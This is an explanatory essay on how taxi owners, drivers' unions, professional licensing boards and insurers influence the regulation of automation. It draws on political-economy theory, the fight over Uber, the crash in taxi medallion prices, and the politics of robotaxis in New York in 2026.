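# How taxi owners, trucking unions and insurers shaped the rules for driverless vehicles, and what that predicts for AI in medicine, law and finance

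## What do licence holders, unions and insurers stand to lose from automation?

In most countries a person needs the government's permission to drive a taxi, haul freight, treat patients, argue a case in court or sell insurance. The permission protects the public from incompetent or dishonest providers and shields those who hold it from competition. Machines now do some of this work, such as driving paying passengers in several cities and drafting contracts. Incumbents, meaning the people, firms and associations that already earn a living under a market's existing rules, therefore have a reason to ask lawmakers for new ones. Only some incumbents are licensed professions, and they do not all stand to lose the same thing.

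### Four kinds of incumbent

The owner of a taxi medallion holds a transferable permit to operate one taxi in a city that caps the number of permits. The permit is tied to a vehicle, not a skill, and some owners never drive but lease the cab to someone else. Since the city does not issue more permits whenever demand grows, fares and lease payments can stay above what open competition would allow. Incumbents earn this extra income only because a rule limits competition, and economists call it rent. Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver on board, take the rent away if they may operate outside the cap, much as Uber and Lyft did before medallion prices fell. If the city made robotaxi companies buy or lease medallions, the owner might do well, but the driver who leases the cab would still be out of work.

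An occupational licence is government permission that an individual, such as a truck driver, doctor or lawyer, must hold to do a job legally. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these licences from business permits in fixed supply, because a licence makes entry harder but does not directly cap the number of people who enter. Truck drivers typically need some weeks of training and a test, so the licence does little to raise their pay, and automation threatens the wage itself. Doctors and lawyers spend years qualifying, and a machine that reads a scan or drafts a will threatens the return on those years.

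Doctors are well placed to use AI themselves. A human-sign-off rule requires a licensed person to make or approve a decision that an AI system could make. Under such a rule, the software becomes equipment in the doctor's practice, and the doctor keeps the fee. The equivalent for truck drivers is a human-operator rule, which requires a trained person inside a vehicle that can drive itself. This rule saves the driver's job, but the trucking company then pays for both the machine and the driver, so it has a strong reason to oppose the rule.

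A union depends on members, dues and the threat of a strike. Driverless trucks weaken all three, and a strike does little to a fleet that can run without drivers. A union can also protect itself by negotiating a contract, while a medallion owner has nobody to bargain with.

In insurance, the firm holds the licence, and driverless cars would change what it insures rather than replace it. If driverless cars crash less, premiums should shrink. If blame for a crash moves from the driver to the manufacturer, millions of household policies could give way to a few contracts with large companies, some of them rich enough to carry the risk alone. In the meantime, insurers profit from fewer crashes on policies already sold, and they buy automation for their own pricing and claims work. Their loss is the slowest and least certain of the four.

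### Why a small group can beat a large one

Suppose that a rule limiting taxis costs each of a city's 4 million residents $10 a year in higher fares, or $40 million in total. If all of it goes to 10,000 permit holders, each receives $4,000 a year. Permit holders will therefore be far more willing than residents to spend evenings at public hearings on the rule. They could also lose more than their yearly income from the rule, because permits can be sold. A buyer who wants an 8% return would pay $50,000 for $4,000 a year forever, and the permit would lose that value as soon as buyers believed repeal was imminent.

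The economist Mancur Olson gave the general reason in *collective action* (Olson 2008). If a group wins something that benefits every member, those who contributed nothing also benefit, so each member would rather let the others contribute. A member who acts alone gets only a tenth of the resulting benefit in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group of a million. This is why no major country has an organisation that enrols most of its consumers and works mainly for them, though all of them would gain from one.

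By this reasoning, 10,000 permit holders are not a small group either. One owner who spent $100,000 on a campaign would get back $4,000 a year. Olson named two ways such a group can still act. One is that some members may have much larger stakes than others. A fleet with 500 permits collects $2 million a year from the rule, which is enough to lobby alone while the owners of single cabs benefit without contributing. Otherwise the group needs what Olson called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributed. Unions have the picket line and the closed shop, where membership is a condition of employment. Medical and legal associations offer referrals, insurance and journals, and in some places lawyers must join the bar to practise. Olson observed that physicians and attorneys usually organised before labour unions emerged, and skilled workers before unskilled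 ones. If so, the professions are better equipped than drivers to organise against automation.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied the argument to legislators. A party needs votes and money, and an industry can supply both. A representative who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies and earns little gratitude from voters, who each stood to lose only a few dollars. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry will generally prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. He also expected industries to try to suppress substitutes, and his examples included building unions that used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials.

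Stigler's main case is relevant today because the truck was then the new technology and the railroad was the incumbent. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads ran longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the highways were better. Heavy trucks break up bad roads, so that last result is also consistent with legislatures protecting public property.

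Later writers have respected Stigler's theory without being convinced by it. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (ProMarket, 2022) credits him with opening the political analysis of regulation, but not with settling it. Another critic in ProMarket called his regressions crude and thought events had quickly overtaken the theory. Congress loosened federal control of airlines in 1978 and of trucking in 1980, against the wishes of many incumbents those controls had protected.

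Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, had by then built a limit into the theory. In a 1976 paper in the *Journal of Law & Economics*, Peltzman described a politician whose support M rises with the incumbents' profit π and falls with the price p that consumers pay. Profit itself depends on the price, π = f(p). The politician raises the price until the support gained from incumbents equals the support lost among consumers:

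M_π · f′(p) = −M_p

Consumers dislike higher prices, so the right-hand side is positive, and f′(p) must be positive as well. At the price the politician picks, profit is still rising with price, so the incumbents would prefer a higher one. Their protection is therefore partial, and it should weaken as the cost to consumers grows, for example if robotaxis became so cheap that the taxi rule cost each resident $300 a year instead of $10.

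The example also leaves out lobbyists on the other side. Stigler noticed that occupations employed by businesses were less often licensed, since employers can organise to resist, and that states with many livestock farmers were slower to license veterinarians. Truck drivers work for companies that would save money by replacing them, whereas patients and legal clients are scattered and harder to organise. The firms that build driverless cars or AI systems are also few and rich and have a lot at stake. Permit holders therefore face another small group as well as 4 million residents who pay little attention, so we can't predict who will win from the concentration of interests alone.

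### Bootleggers and Baptists

Incumbents seldom say that they want protection. The economist Bruce Yandle went to Washington hoping to teach regulators some economics, and was surprised to find industry representatives who feared losing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he offered an explanation. Baptists lobby openly, for moral reasons, for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support the same laws because their legal competitors have to shut. The regulator is content because the law is easy to administer. Yandle concluded that industry and labour want regulators to protect them from competition, technological change and losses that threaten profits and jobs.

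With driverless trucks, the Baptists might be the family of somebody killed in a crash and the bootleggers a drivers' union. Nobody in the coalition needs to lie, and a driver may sincerely want both safer roads and protected jobs. But the coalition affects which rule results. A law requiring a person in the cab satisfies both groups, while a law requiring the truck to prove a lower crash rate than human drivers might satisfy the family but would do nothing for the union once the truck had passed. Yandle also noted that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules, which are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong, and this preference further favours requiring a person in the cab.

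The label "bootleggers and Baptists" invites more cynicism than the theory supports. A rule can be useful even if somebody profits from it, and finding both groups behind a rule does not show which one got it passed. Yandle himself called the theory crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999). The theory also allows for technology to make a protected business obsolete, so that the old rules hold its owners back, as Yandle thought had happened to the AT&T telephone monopoly. A taxi fleet that wants to run robotaxis would be in much the same position.

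### What 150 years of licensing laws show

The best evidence on the mixture of motives comes from a study by Carollo and colleagues, revised in June 2026. They used state session laws to record when the 48 contiguous states began to regulate each of more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. Licensing laws covered about 6% of American workers in 1950 and cover more than 20% today.

To test whether states regulate occupations to protect the public, the researchers used descriptions of each occupation's tasks to score how much harm an error could do, how complex the work is, and how closely the worker deals with the public. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the harm score was about seven percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state in 2020. States also tended to regulate riskier occupations earlier, but licensing later spread to jobs where the safety argument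 is weaker.

The study looks for a private motive using the founding dates of 411 state associations in nine occupations, including physicians, lawyers, nurses, accountants and real estate brokers. Within five years of an association's founding, the chance that the state regulated the occupation rose by over 20 percentage points. That chance had not been rising before the associations were founded, which makes it hard to argue that regulation was coming anyway. National associations had no such effect, and neither did state associations of civil engineers. The engineers' exception supports the argument, because their national society at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills.

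Carollo and colleagues also used immigration to test whether competition leads to regulation. Both might follow from something else, such as a growing city, so they needed a burst of competition that local conditions had not caused. Immigrants in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries tended to settle where people from their country already lived, and to take the kinds of job their compatriots held in other states. The researchers could therefore use national arrivals to predict how many newcomers would enter a given trade in a given state. One extra predicted immigrant per native worker over five years raised the conditional probability of regulation by 11%. The predictions tracked actual arrivals closely before a state regulated the trade and less closely afterwards, which suggests that the laws kept newcomers out.

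Such laws last. States permanently repealed fewer than 5% of them, often after the trade had all but vanished, as with horseshoers and watchmakers.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that public and private motives worked together. In their model, a professional association gains from a licence both because it keeps rivals out and because it makes customers trust the service and pay more for it. Even a politician who cared nothing for the public would therefore license risky work more readily. But politicians in the model still give organised groups too much weight. If a politician gives the general welfare a weight of ψ relative to political contributions, each dollar to an organised group counts 1 + ψ times and each dollar to anyone else counts only ψ times. With ψ = 1, lawmakers would accept a rule that cost our 4 million residents up to $80 million in order to give the permit holders $40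 million.

These findings may not apply to machines. The immigration test looked at competition from people, and the nine occupations in the association test include no drivers. Commercial truck drivers are also licensed largely because of a federal mandate, which doesn't fit well with the story of a local association lobbying its state legislature.

Licensing can also be defended as a way to protect workers. Pasquale and Vaheesan argue in *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 2)* that governments construct markets through property, contract and patent law, so licensing is one more way of structuring a market, not a special intrusion. They think licensing rightly combines consumer protection with stable work and decent wages, and that some occupations need more of it. They cite 43 deaths over ten years in unlicensed day care in Virginia, but give no death rate for licensed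 day care, so the figure doesn't show that licences reduce the danger. It is harder to dismiss their broader point that a drivers' union trying to preserve jobs has an aim a democracy may choose to share.

Medicine shows the risk of limiting entry to a profession too tightly. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes figures from Joshua Gottlieb and Sean Nicholson showing that the American population grew by 50% from 1980 to 2025 while first-year places for the MD degree grew by 34%, and that the country has 2.7 practising physicians per 1,000 people against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Scarcity on that scale raises doctors' incomes, but it is also an argument for letting machines do some of the work.

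### Who writes the rules

Taxi owners petition city commissions, truck drivers' unions lobby legislatures, and insurers answer to state insurance commissioners, so all three have to persuade somebody else. Doctors, dentists and lawyers, by contrast, often sit on the bodies that regulate their own professions.

Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, attended dozens of licensing board meetings in Nashville and told the Hoover Institution (2026) that the boards are "born captured". Most members practise the occupation full time and regulate it a few days a quarter. After reading a year of disciplinary decisions, she found that some boards were ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work, which usually came from a licence holder, than on a customer complaint of the kind that is supposed to justify licensing. Board members talked more about status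 than money. Allensworth supports licensing in principle for work that clients cannot easily assess and that requires judgement no one could write down as rules. She prefers the British system for doctors, in which at least half of the decision-makers come from outside medicine.

One of Allensworth's Tennessee cases involved AI. In an interview for Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), she described a programmer who sold schools and hospitals software that recognised the faces of people barred from the premises. The state's board of alarm installers decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to require a licence. The programmer lost months, and by his account competitors caught up and the business failed. The board had interpreted an old law broadly, without any legislator voting on facial recognition, and lawyers can do the same with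 the ban on unauthorised practice of law.

Dentists in North Carolina did the same on a larger scale. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015) describes a board on which practising dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of eight seats. Around 2003, people who were not dentists began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the newcomers to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime, though the state's dental law did not mention whitening. The newcomers left the market.

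The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, sued the board, and the Court sided with the commission by six votes to three. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates can claim a state's immunity from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not work in the market concerned. The ruling did not abolish such boards or affect laws that legislatures pass themselves. A medical or legal board that sends letters to stop an AI company therefore runs some antitrust risk, while a legislature can require human sign-off at the profession's request without any risk under this doctrine.

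Drivers, then, usually need somebody to pass a new law. Professionals can often rely on one that already exists and that their colleagues enforce.

### Speed, slow and distort

These coalitions could affect the oversight of AI in three ways. They could speed it up by bringing safety rules and inspections forward, for instance by winning a law that makes companies report crashes. They could slow it down by delaying such rules, perhaps by blocking a bill that would have set up testing because it would also have allowed driverless cars. They could also distort it by aiming the rules at protecting incumbents rather than preventing harm, and the North Carolina letters are a clear example of this.

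Slowing a technology is different from slowing its oversight. A city that keeps robotaxis out delays them, but it may have no safety standard ready when it lets them in. The categories can also overlap, since a coalition can rush through a rule that targets the wrong thing. One way to check a rule for distortion is to ask what evidence would end it. A requirement that lapses once a vehicle has a good enough crash record is at least tied to harm. If no crash record would be good enough to remove the driver from the cab, the rule is protecting something else, perhaps a job that voters have decided they want to keep.

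## What happened when taxi owners fought Uber and Lyft?

Between about 2011 and 2019, taxi owners across the United States tried to keep out Uber and Lyft, companies whose apps match passengers with people driving their own cars. This is the closest precedent for what taxi owners can do against a new rival. They had a lot to lose and had long known the officials who regulated them, and they won many of the early disputes. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2024) counts 130 local bans on ride-hailing in 64 cities between 2009 and 2019. By the end of 2019, however, 49 states had legalised ride-hailing.

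### Launching first and asking later

City governments set the number of taxis, their fares and the rules for vetting drivers. Uber argued that these rules did not apply to it because it was a technology company that owned no cars. Its cheap service, UberX, used drivers without professional licences, and Uber usually launched it without asking the city. Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019) interviewed Uber managers and city officials for *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*. A launch team arrived with a playbook, hired local managers and recruited drivers, typically within about eight weeks, and then attracted passengers with discounts. One regional manager said the company had never considered how powerful the local taxi firms were, since it expected hostility everywhere.

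Regulators fined Uber and Lyft and impounded cars, but the companies kept operating. In *Uber State Interference*, Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues (2018) describe the companies' tactics using lobbying disclosures, officials' emails and interviews. They were openly hostile to Uber and wrote for two organisations that campaign for workers, but many of their figures come from public records. Pennsylvania's utilities commission sought $11.3 million from Uber for more than 120,000 violations and settled for $3.5 million. In Portland, Oregon, Uber identified the accounts of 16 officials and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers, who were trying to catch drivers by requesting rides.

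By the time a council voted, many of its constituents were using Uber, and the company recruited them to lobby for it. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen 2018) describes the best-known case. When Mayor Bill de Blasio of New York proposed limiting the number of Uber cars in 2015, the company added a "DeBlasio" tab to its app through which riders could complain to the city. He dropped the plan within days, and the city did not cap ride-hailing cars until August 2018. In Miami-Dade County, Uber emailed every rider in the area a one-click link to their commissioner and copied the commission's chair on the messages. The chair withdrew a proposal that would have made the rules for taxis and ride-hailing cars more equal.

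A resident who would never attend a hearing on taxi rules may well tap a link, so the app removed much of the obstacle that Olson thought kept consumers from organising. But the riders had not organised themselves. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call this arrangement "surrogate representation". They argue that customers and drivers had no independent power, and that Uber spoke for them when its interests matched theirs. They call the result "challenger capture", in which the newcomer, rather than the incumbent, largely gets the rules it wants.

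When a city refused to change its rules, the companies turned to the state legislature. Austin, Texas, required fingerprint checks of ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft spent $8.6 million on a ballot measure to replace the city's rules and lost, and two days later, in May 2016, they stopped operating there. A year later the Texas legislature passed a law that overrode the city's rules, and the companies returned. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules. Borkholder and colleagues found that 41 states had taken some or all control of ride-hailing away from their cities by the start of 2018.

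Uber and Lyft had an advantage in state capitals because taxi firms and drivers knew their city councillors but seldom had the same access to state legislators. Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. State legislators could also decide whether Uber and Lyft drivers were employees, which cities mostly could not. In 25 states they passed laws or rules that treated the drivers as non-employees, saving the companies the cost of benefits such as unemployment insurance.

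### Why some cities banned Uber and others did not

Taxi firms opposed Uber everywhere, so their opposition alone cannot explain why only some cities gave in to it. Paik and colleagues examined 174 cities that UberX entered between 2011 and 2015, and found that 62 of them, about 36%, banned it shortly afterwards. They counted a city as banning ride-hailing if it ordered the companies to stop, sued them, fined or arrested drivers, or passed rules so strict that Uber or Lyft left.

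They suspected that mayors who kept winning elections had less need to please passengers and could favour local firms, whose owners they had had years to get to know. They measured electoral security by the number of terms the mayor had won by the time Uber arrived. For a typical city, each additional term raised the probability of a ban by about four percentage points. When they matched cities with similar characteristics, those whose mayor was in a third or later term were 19 percentage points more likely to ban Uber, though that estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 40 points.

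The effect of having a secure mayor varied with city size and unemployment. With a four-term mayor, the model predicts a ban in 46% of smaller cities but only 11% of larger ones, where consumer groups and the press are better placed to object. It predicts a ban in 45% of cities with low unemployment and 18% of those with high unemployment. The researchers think that mayors of cities with high unemployment valued the driving jobs.

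A mayor's long time in office is only a rough sign of weak political competition, since some mayors last because voters like them. The structure of the taxi trade also seems to have mattered. Bans were more likely where the average taxi company had more revenue and, controlling for company revenue, less likely where the local industry as a whole was bigger. This fits Olson's point about groups with a few large members, but Paik and colleagues included these figures only as controls, not to test that point.

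### What the rider campaigns achieved

Wen and colleagues asked whether recruiting riders worked. For each state and year from 2012 to 2019, they recorded whether the ride-hailing companies had urged riders to petition the state government, and when the state legalised ride-hailing. They also counted how many of four safety rules each state adopted: insurance above a level the companies had agreed with insurers in 2015, fingerprint checks, an extra commercial licence for drivers, and yearly third-party vehicle inspections. Taxi firms wanted all four rules, and the ride-hailing companies opposed them.

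Rider campaigns were associated with a more than fourfold increase in the chance of legalisation, but also with safety rules that were over 75% stricter on this count. Conventional lobbying was associated with both outcomes the companies wanted. When their share of a state's registered lobbyists was one standard deviation higher, legalisation was almost 50% more likely and the rules were about 20% less strict.

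Uber's campaigns to get riders to write to legislators were linked with stricter rules, probably because riders wanted Uber to exist but did not share its dislike of background checks. The link was stronger where state elections were close and where the press had reported more assaults and crashes. It appeared when riders could write their own messages and vanished when they could only send the company's standard text. Wen and colleagues could not obtain the messages, so they present this explanation as suggestive. They found less support for the idea that companies accepted strict rules in exchange for legalisation, because the link also held for rules passed after legalisation. Uber may have noticed the problem, since its campaigns peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply while it kept hiring lobbyists.

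The effect of the campaigns is hard to isolate because companies presumably ran them where they were already in trouble, and those states might have passed strict rules anyway. The researchers tried to address this by using protests by Airbnb hosts, who rent out their homes through an app, to predict where Uber would campaign. But legislators who distrust one platform may also distrust the other, and Wen and colleagues make no claim about cause and effect.

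The stricter rules were little consolation to taxi owners. By 2019, only five states required fingerprint checks of ride-hailing drivers, and fourteen required the extra inspections.

### The same company in Germany and Sweden

Thelen compared the American fight with those in Germany and Sweden, using interviews, official documents and 631 newspaper articles. The German comparison is the most useful because the taxi market there had been much like the American one, with caps set by cities and well-organised owners. Uber introduced its cheap service in Germany in April 2014, and by March 2015 a Frankfurt court had banned it nationwide.

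In Germany, the taxi industry's national associations and national taxi app took Uber to court before it could recruit enough drivers to win a loyal public. The courts had to decide whether Uber had broken the law, so its popularity with passengers hardly mattered. Taxi owners presented themselves as part of the public transport system, and transport officials and politicians from both main parties sided with them. In the United States, Uber dealt with one city or state at a time and portrayed each dispute as a choice between innovation and a taxi monopoly.

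Sweden had abolished its limits on taxi numbers in 1990, so Uber could operate there as another taxi company. The conflict was over tax, because Uber handled payments through the Netherlands and the Swedish authorities could not see what drivers earned. Taxi firms, unions and tax officials joined forces and appealed to the public as taxpayers rather than as passengers. Uber stopped using unlicensed drivers in 2016 but kept operating with licensed ones, while the government worked on new equipment rules that would let it track drivers' income.

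Thelen concludes that the outcome depended more on which issue became prominent and who allied with whom than on how strong the taxi lobby was. Three countries are too few to settle the matter, and newspaper coverage is a loose measure of political influence. German owners could also act nationally within weeks, which is a kind of strength the Americans lacked. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that a lobby's money and local connections are not enough than that its strength is unimportant.

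### The medallion crash

American taxi owners lost much of the value of their permits, called medallions. Bagchi's *A Tale of Two Cities* used New York's sales records, excluding family transfers and other deals that did not reflect a market price. Medallions for individual owners peaked at about $1 million and sold for a median of $525,000 in the last quarter of 2016. Fleet medallions fell from $1.2 million to about $625,000. Chicago medallions, which had reached $360,000, lost roughly 80% of their value.

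Prices in both cities tended to be lower when more people searched Google for "Uber". Bagchi is cautious about attributing this to Uber, because New York prices kept rising for two or three years after the company arrived in 2011, and the city also began licensing a new class of cab for areas outside central Manhattan.

Competition could still account for a fall of this size. A medallion's price depends on what is left after the owner has paid for the car, the fuel and the driver. If a cab takes in $100,000 a year and costs $80,000 to run, a 10% drop in takings halves the profit and should halve the medallion's price. Quartz reports a drop of about 10% for New York's yellow cabs after Uber arrived. But competition cannot explain why the price had climbed from $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014 while drivers' incomes barely changed.

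In a 2019 investigation for the *New York Times*, Rosenthal blamed a group of industry leaders who pushed up medallion prices and steered thousands of drivers into reckless loans. One driver signed a contract that required him to pay $1.7 million, though he made about $30,000 that year. The city also raised about $850 million by selling 1,000 medallions between 2004 and 2014, according to BNN Bloomberg, and promoted them as solid investments. More than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy by the time of the investigation. Eight taxi drivers killed themselves in 2018, and Gothamist reports that many had cited their debts.

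In 2021 the city offered $65 million in grants, including $20,000 per owner towards renegotiating a loan. Drivers wanted more. Some went on hunger strike for 15 days, after which the city agreed to better terms that November. The main lender, Marblegate, held the loans of about 3,000 drivers, who owed $550,000 on average. Under the final deal, which the City of New York (2022) announced the following year, lenders cut each loan to no more than $200,000. The city paid $30,000 of that and guaranteed the rest, which the owner would repay at up to $1,234 a month for up to 25 years.

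An owner who makes every payment will pay about $370,000 for a medallion that was selling for about $100,000 when the first grants began. The deal therefore made the debt bearable but did not restore what owners had lost. New York Focus' *'I Don't See No Future'* (2024) reports that the city had made nearly $62 million in down payments by May 2024, enough for a little over 2,000 medallions, and that hundreds of drivers were still in debt because their lenders would not take part.

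### What carries over to robotaxis

Drivers' organisations had reason to conclude that they should fight a service before it starts, since most cities that tried to remove Uber once it was operating failed. They also had reason to watch the state capital as closely as city hall, and not to rely on the medallion. It gave no protection against a competitor that could operate without one, and many drivers who bought one ended up worse off than if they had not. Drivers gained more from the hunger strike than from the cap on permits.

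In Seattle, taxi and ride-hailing drivers instead worked together with a local branch of the Teamsters union, and in 2015 the city council voted unanimously to let both groups bargain collectively with the companies. Uber and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce challenged the law in court, and the case was still unresolved in early 2018. But the law treated Uber drivers as allies of taxi drivers at a time when Uber was recruiting its drivers to lobby for the company.

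Like Uber, robotaxi companies can hire lobbyists, ask states to overrule cities, and point to satisfied passengers elsewhere, but they have no drivers to campaign for them. Uber could also promise mayors new jobs for their cities, which may be why cities with high unemployment were slower to ban it, whereas robotaxis threaten the work of both taxi and Uber drivers.

In many places, robotaxi companies also need permission before they launch. Uber's drivers could already drive legally, and the argument was over whether they needed a taxi permit as well. The law may not allow a driverless car to carry passengers at all, and a company that has not launched has no local riders to call on for political support. Uber soon operated in cities whose councils did nothing in 2014, but robotaxis cannot launch in a state that requires a human driver, such as New York, until lawmakers change the law.

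## Why can robotaxis carry passengers in San Francisco but not in New York?

Anyone in San Francisco can pay for a ride in a car with no driver, but no company may sell such rides anywhere in New York State. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has been trying to. By June 2026 it was selling more than 500,000 rides a week in ten American cities, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). Waymo runs much the same cars everywhere, so the difference must come from the places, mainly from what state law already allowed when drivers began to organise and who had to agree before a company could start.

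| Place | What the law allows if nobody passes anything new | Who can refuse | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Tests with a person ready to take control | Governor, legislature, and the city for its own streets | No driverless service |
| Massachusetts | Tests with a person in the car | Governor and legislature | No driverless service |
| Illinois | Waymo's cars with people driving them | Legislature | Pilot bill stuck in committee |
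| Minneapolis | Unclear, as no state law covers driverless cars | City council, if it passes its own rule | Tests with drivers |
| San Francisco | Driverless service with state permits | Two state agencies | Paid driverless rides |
| Phoenix | Driverless service | State officials | Paid driverless rides |
| Austin | Driverless service, now with a state permit | State motor vehicle department | Paid driverless rides |

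### New York

The obstacle to robotaxis in New York began as a rule that drivers of ordinary cars must keep at least one hand on the steering wheel. The Business Council of New York State complained about the rule in a memo asking legislators to change the law. In 2017 the state suspended it for approved tests. FleetOwner's *New York approves one-year autonomous vehicle pilot program* lists the conditions, which included police supervision, at least $5 million of insurance and a licensed driver in the car. The programme was supposed to last a year, but the state still requires an operator in every test vehicle, ready to take over, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*, and a company that wants to test in the city needs a city permit as well as a state one.

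Legislators have had several chances to change this. Bill S344 would let a fully autonomous vehicle run without a human driver, and the New York State Senate (2025) lists versions of it in three consecutive two-year sessions, beginning in 2021. The latest went to the Senate's transportation committee. Bills to legalise the cars were therefore already failing before Waymo had any test cars under its current New York programme, so the unions weren't solely responsible for what happened next.

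In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul tried a quicker route by attaching a change in the law to the annual budget, which legislators cannot simply ignore. The change would have let towns and cities outside New York City opt in to pilots of driverless cabs. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles would have set the terms, and each company it chose would have paid $1 million.

Leaving New York City out of the plan looks like an attempt to avoid the drivers most likely to object, but they objected anyway. Galindo (2026), in *Rideshare drivers raise concerns over robo-taxi proposal*, interviewed a Brooklyn woman who had driven for 11 years and saw the plan as a threat to her work. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which had led the hunger strike over medallion debt and represents more than 20,000 taxi and ride-hailing drivers, also opposed it. Its director, Bhairavi Desai, argued that upstate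 drivers who lost their jobs would come to the city looking for work, because "there is no practical boundary in this industry". TTNews' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) quotes her and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, who had said that a launch outside the city "gives us an opportunity to grow more fans". Uber had overcome city councils with the support of satisfied passengers, and Desai and Mawakana evidently expected a service in Rochester or Buffalo to create similar support for robotaxis.

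Hochul withdrew the plan on 19 February. A spokesman said that after conversations with "stakeholders, including in the legislature", it was clear "the support was not there". The Senate and Assembly had not yet published their own budget proposals, and Karines Reyes, a Bronx Assembly member who opposed the plan, said she and her colleagues had not discussed it as a group. In Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026), Jack O'Donnell, a political strategist, said it seemed almost unprecedented for a governor to drop her own initiative at that stage.

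School bus drivers had come out against the plan two weeks earlier (Jefferson, 2026, *AV Snub*). The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, also opposed it and backed a bill by Reyes and State Senator Luis Sepulveda that would keep a human driver at the wheel of every taxi. Street safety campaigners were sceptical too, but some critics wanted to change the plan rather than stop the cars. In a memo to legislators, *Autonomous Vehicle Authorization* (2026), a group of organisations asked for changes, including a formal vote by the town, city or county to establish local support. Under Hochul's plan, the motor vehicles commissioner would have decided what counted as local support.

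The role of medallion owners is less clear. Popa blames an influential "taxi lobby" along with the mayor and the unions, but Streetsblog's account of the withdrawal mentions neither medallion owners nor the union that represents the city's bus and subway workers. Medallion owners had less reason to fight this plan because it excluded the city where their permits are valid, and the collapse in medallion prices had left many of them with little money for a campaign. If robotaxis come to the city, owners could profit by selling or leasing medallions to the companies. Drivers don't have that option, which may be why the Taxi Workers Alliance was much more visible.

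According to Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, Waymo reported $1.1 million of state lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $13.8 million from Uber and a campaign group that Uber funds. The group's political committee spent about $12 million more supporting Governor Hochul in her primary for re-election. Uber's money went mostly towards a change in car insurance law, which Hochul was also promoting and which largely passed. Uber had the governor's attention, and a drivers' group it supports wanted the robotaxi plan dropped, but none of this shows that she dropped it to please the company.

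Waymo had been testing eight cars in New York City since August 2025, with a person in the driver's seat (City & State NY, 2026), but its permit expired on 31 March 2026. In an opinion column, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, Zipper (2026) wrote that Mayor Zohran Mamdani did not seem eager to revive it. Mamdani has said he will weigh taxi drivers' interests when he decides on rules for the cars. Waymo would therefore need the city's cooperation even under a more favorable state law.

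Waymo has no riders in New York to write to officials, so it has to find other people to speak for it. In September a coalition called A Better Road Forward began campaigning for driverless cars in the state, with money and advice from Waymo. Its advisory board includes a former speaker of the city council, a Buffalo civil rights leader and Mark Schroeder, a former motor vehicles commissioner who says he knows how to talk to unions. Jefferson (2026) reported in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that the group plans advertising, events and a website of testimonials.

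### Uber on the side of the drivers

Ten years after it fought taxi owners, Uber is now an incumbent itself. *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that Uber has been urging lawmakers in New Jersey and Washington, D.C., to make every robotaxi company run a "hybrid network" of driverless and human-driven cars. Uber earns no commission when Waymo runs its own cars through its own app. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020 and now depends on partners for the technology.

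In New Jersey, Uber's lobbyists proposed that human drivers provide at least 85% of an operator's rides during a three-year pilot. To give 15,000 driverless rides a week, a company would also have to provide 85,000 rides with human drivers. Uber already has those drivers, but Waymo would first have to build its own ride-hailing service with human drivers. Waymo calls such rules unnecessary, since it already operates alongside human ride-hailing drivers in several cities.

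This is close to Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, except that the drivers, unlike the Baptists, are protecting their own jobs. Uber wants to remain the intermediary between passengers and cars, and for now the same rule would serve both. Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, said that pressure from Uber and labour had helped delay robotaxis, but that the union was not counting on Uber's support to last. A former Uber executive also saw the company's interests diverging from the drivers', saying, "For AVs to scale, drivers have to lose."

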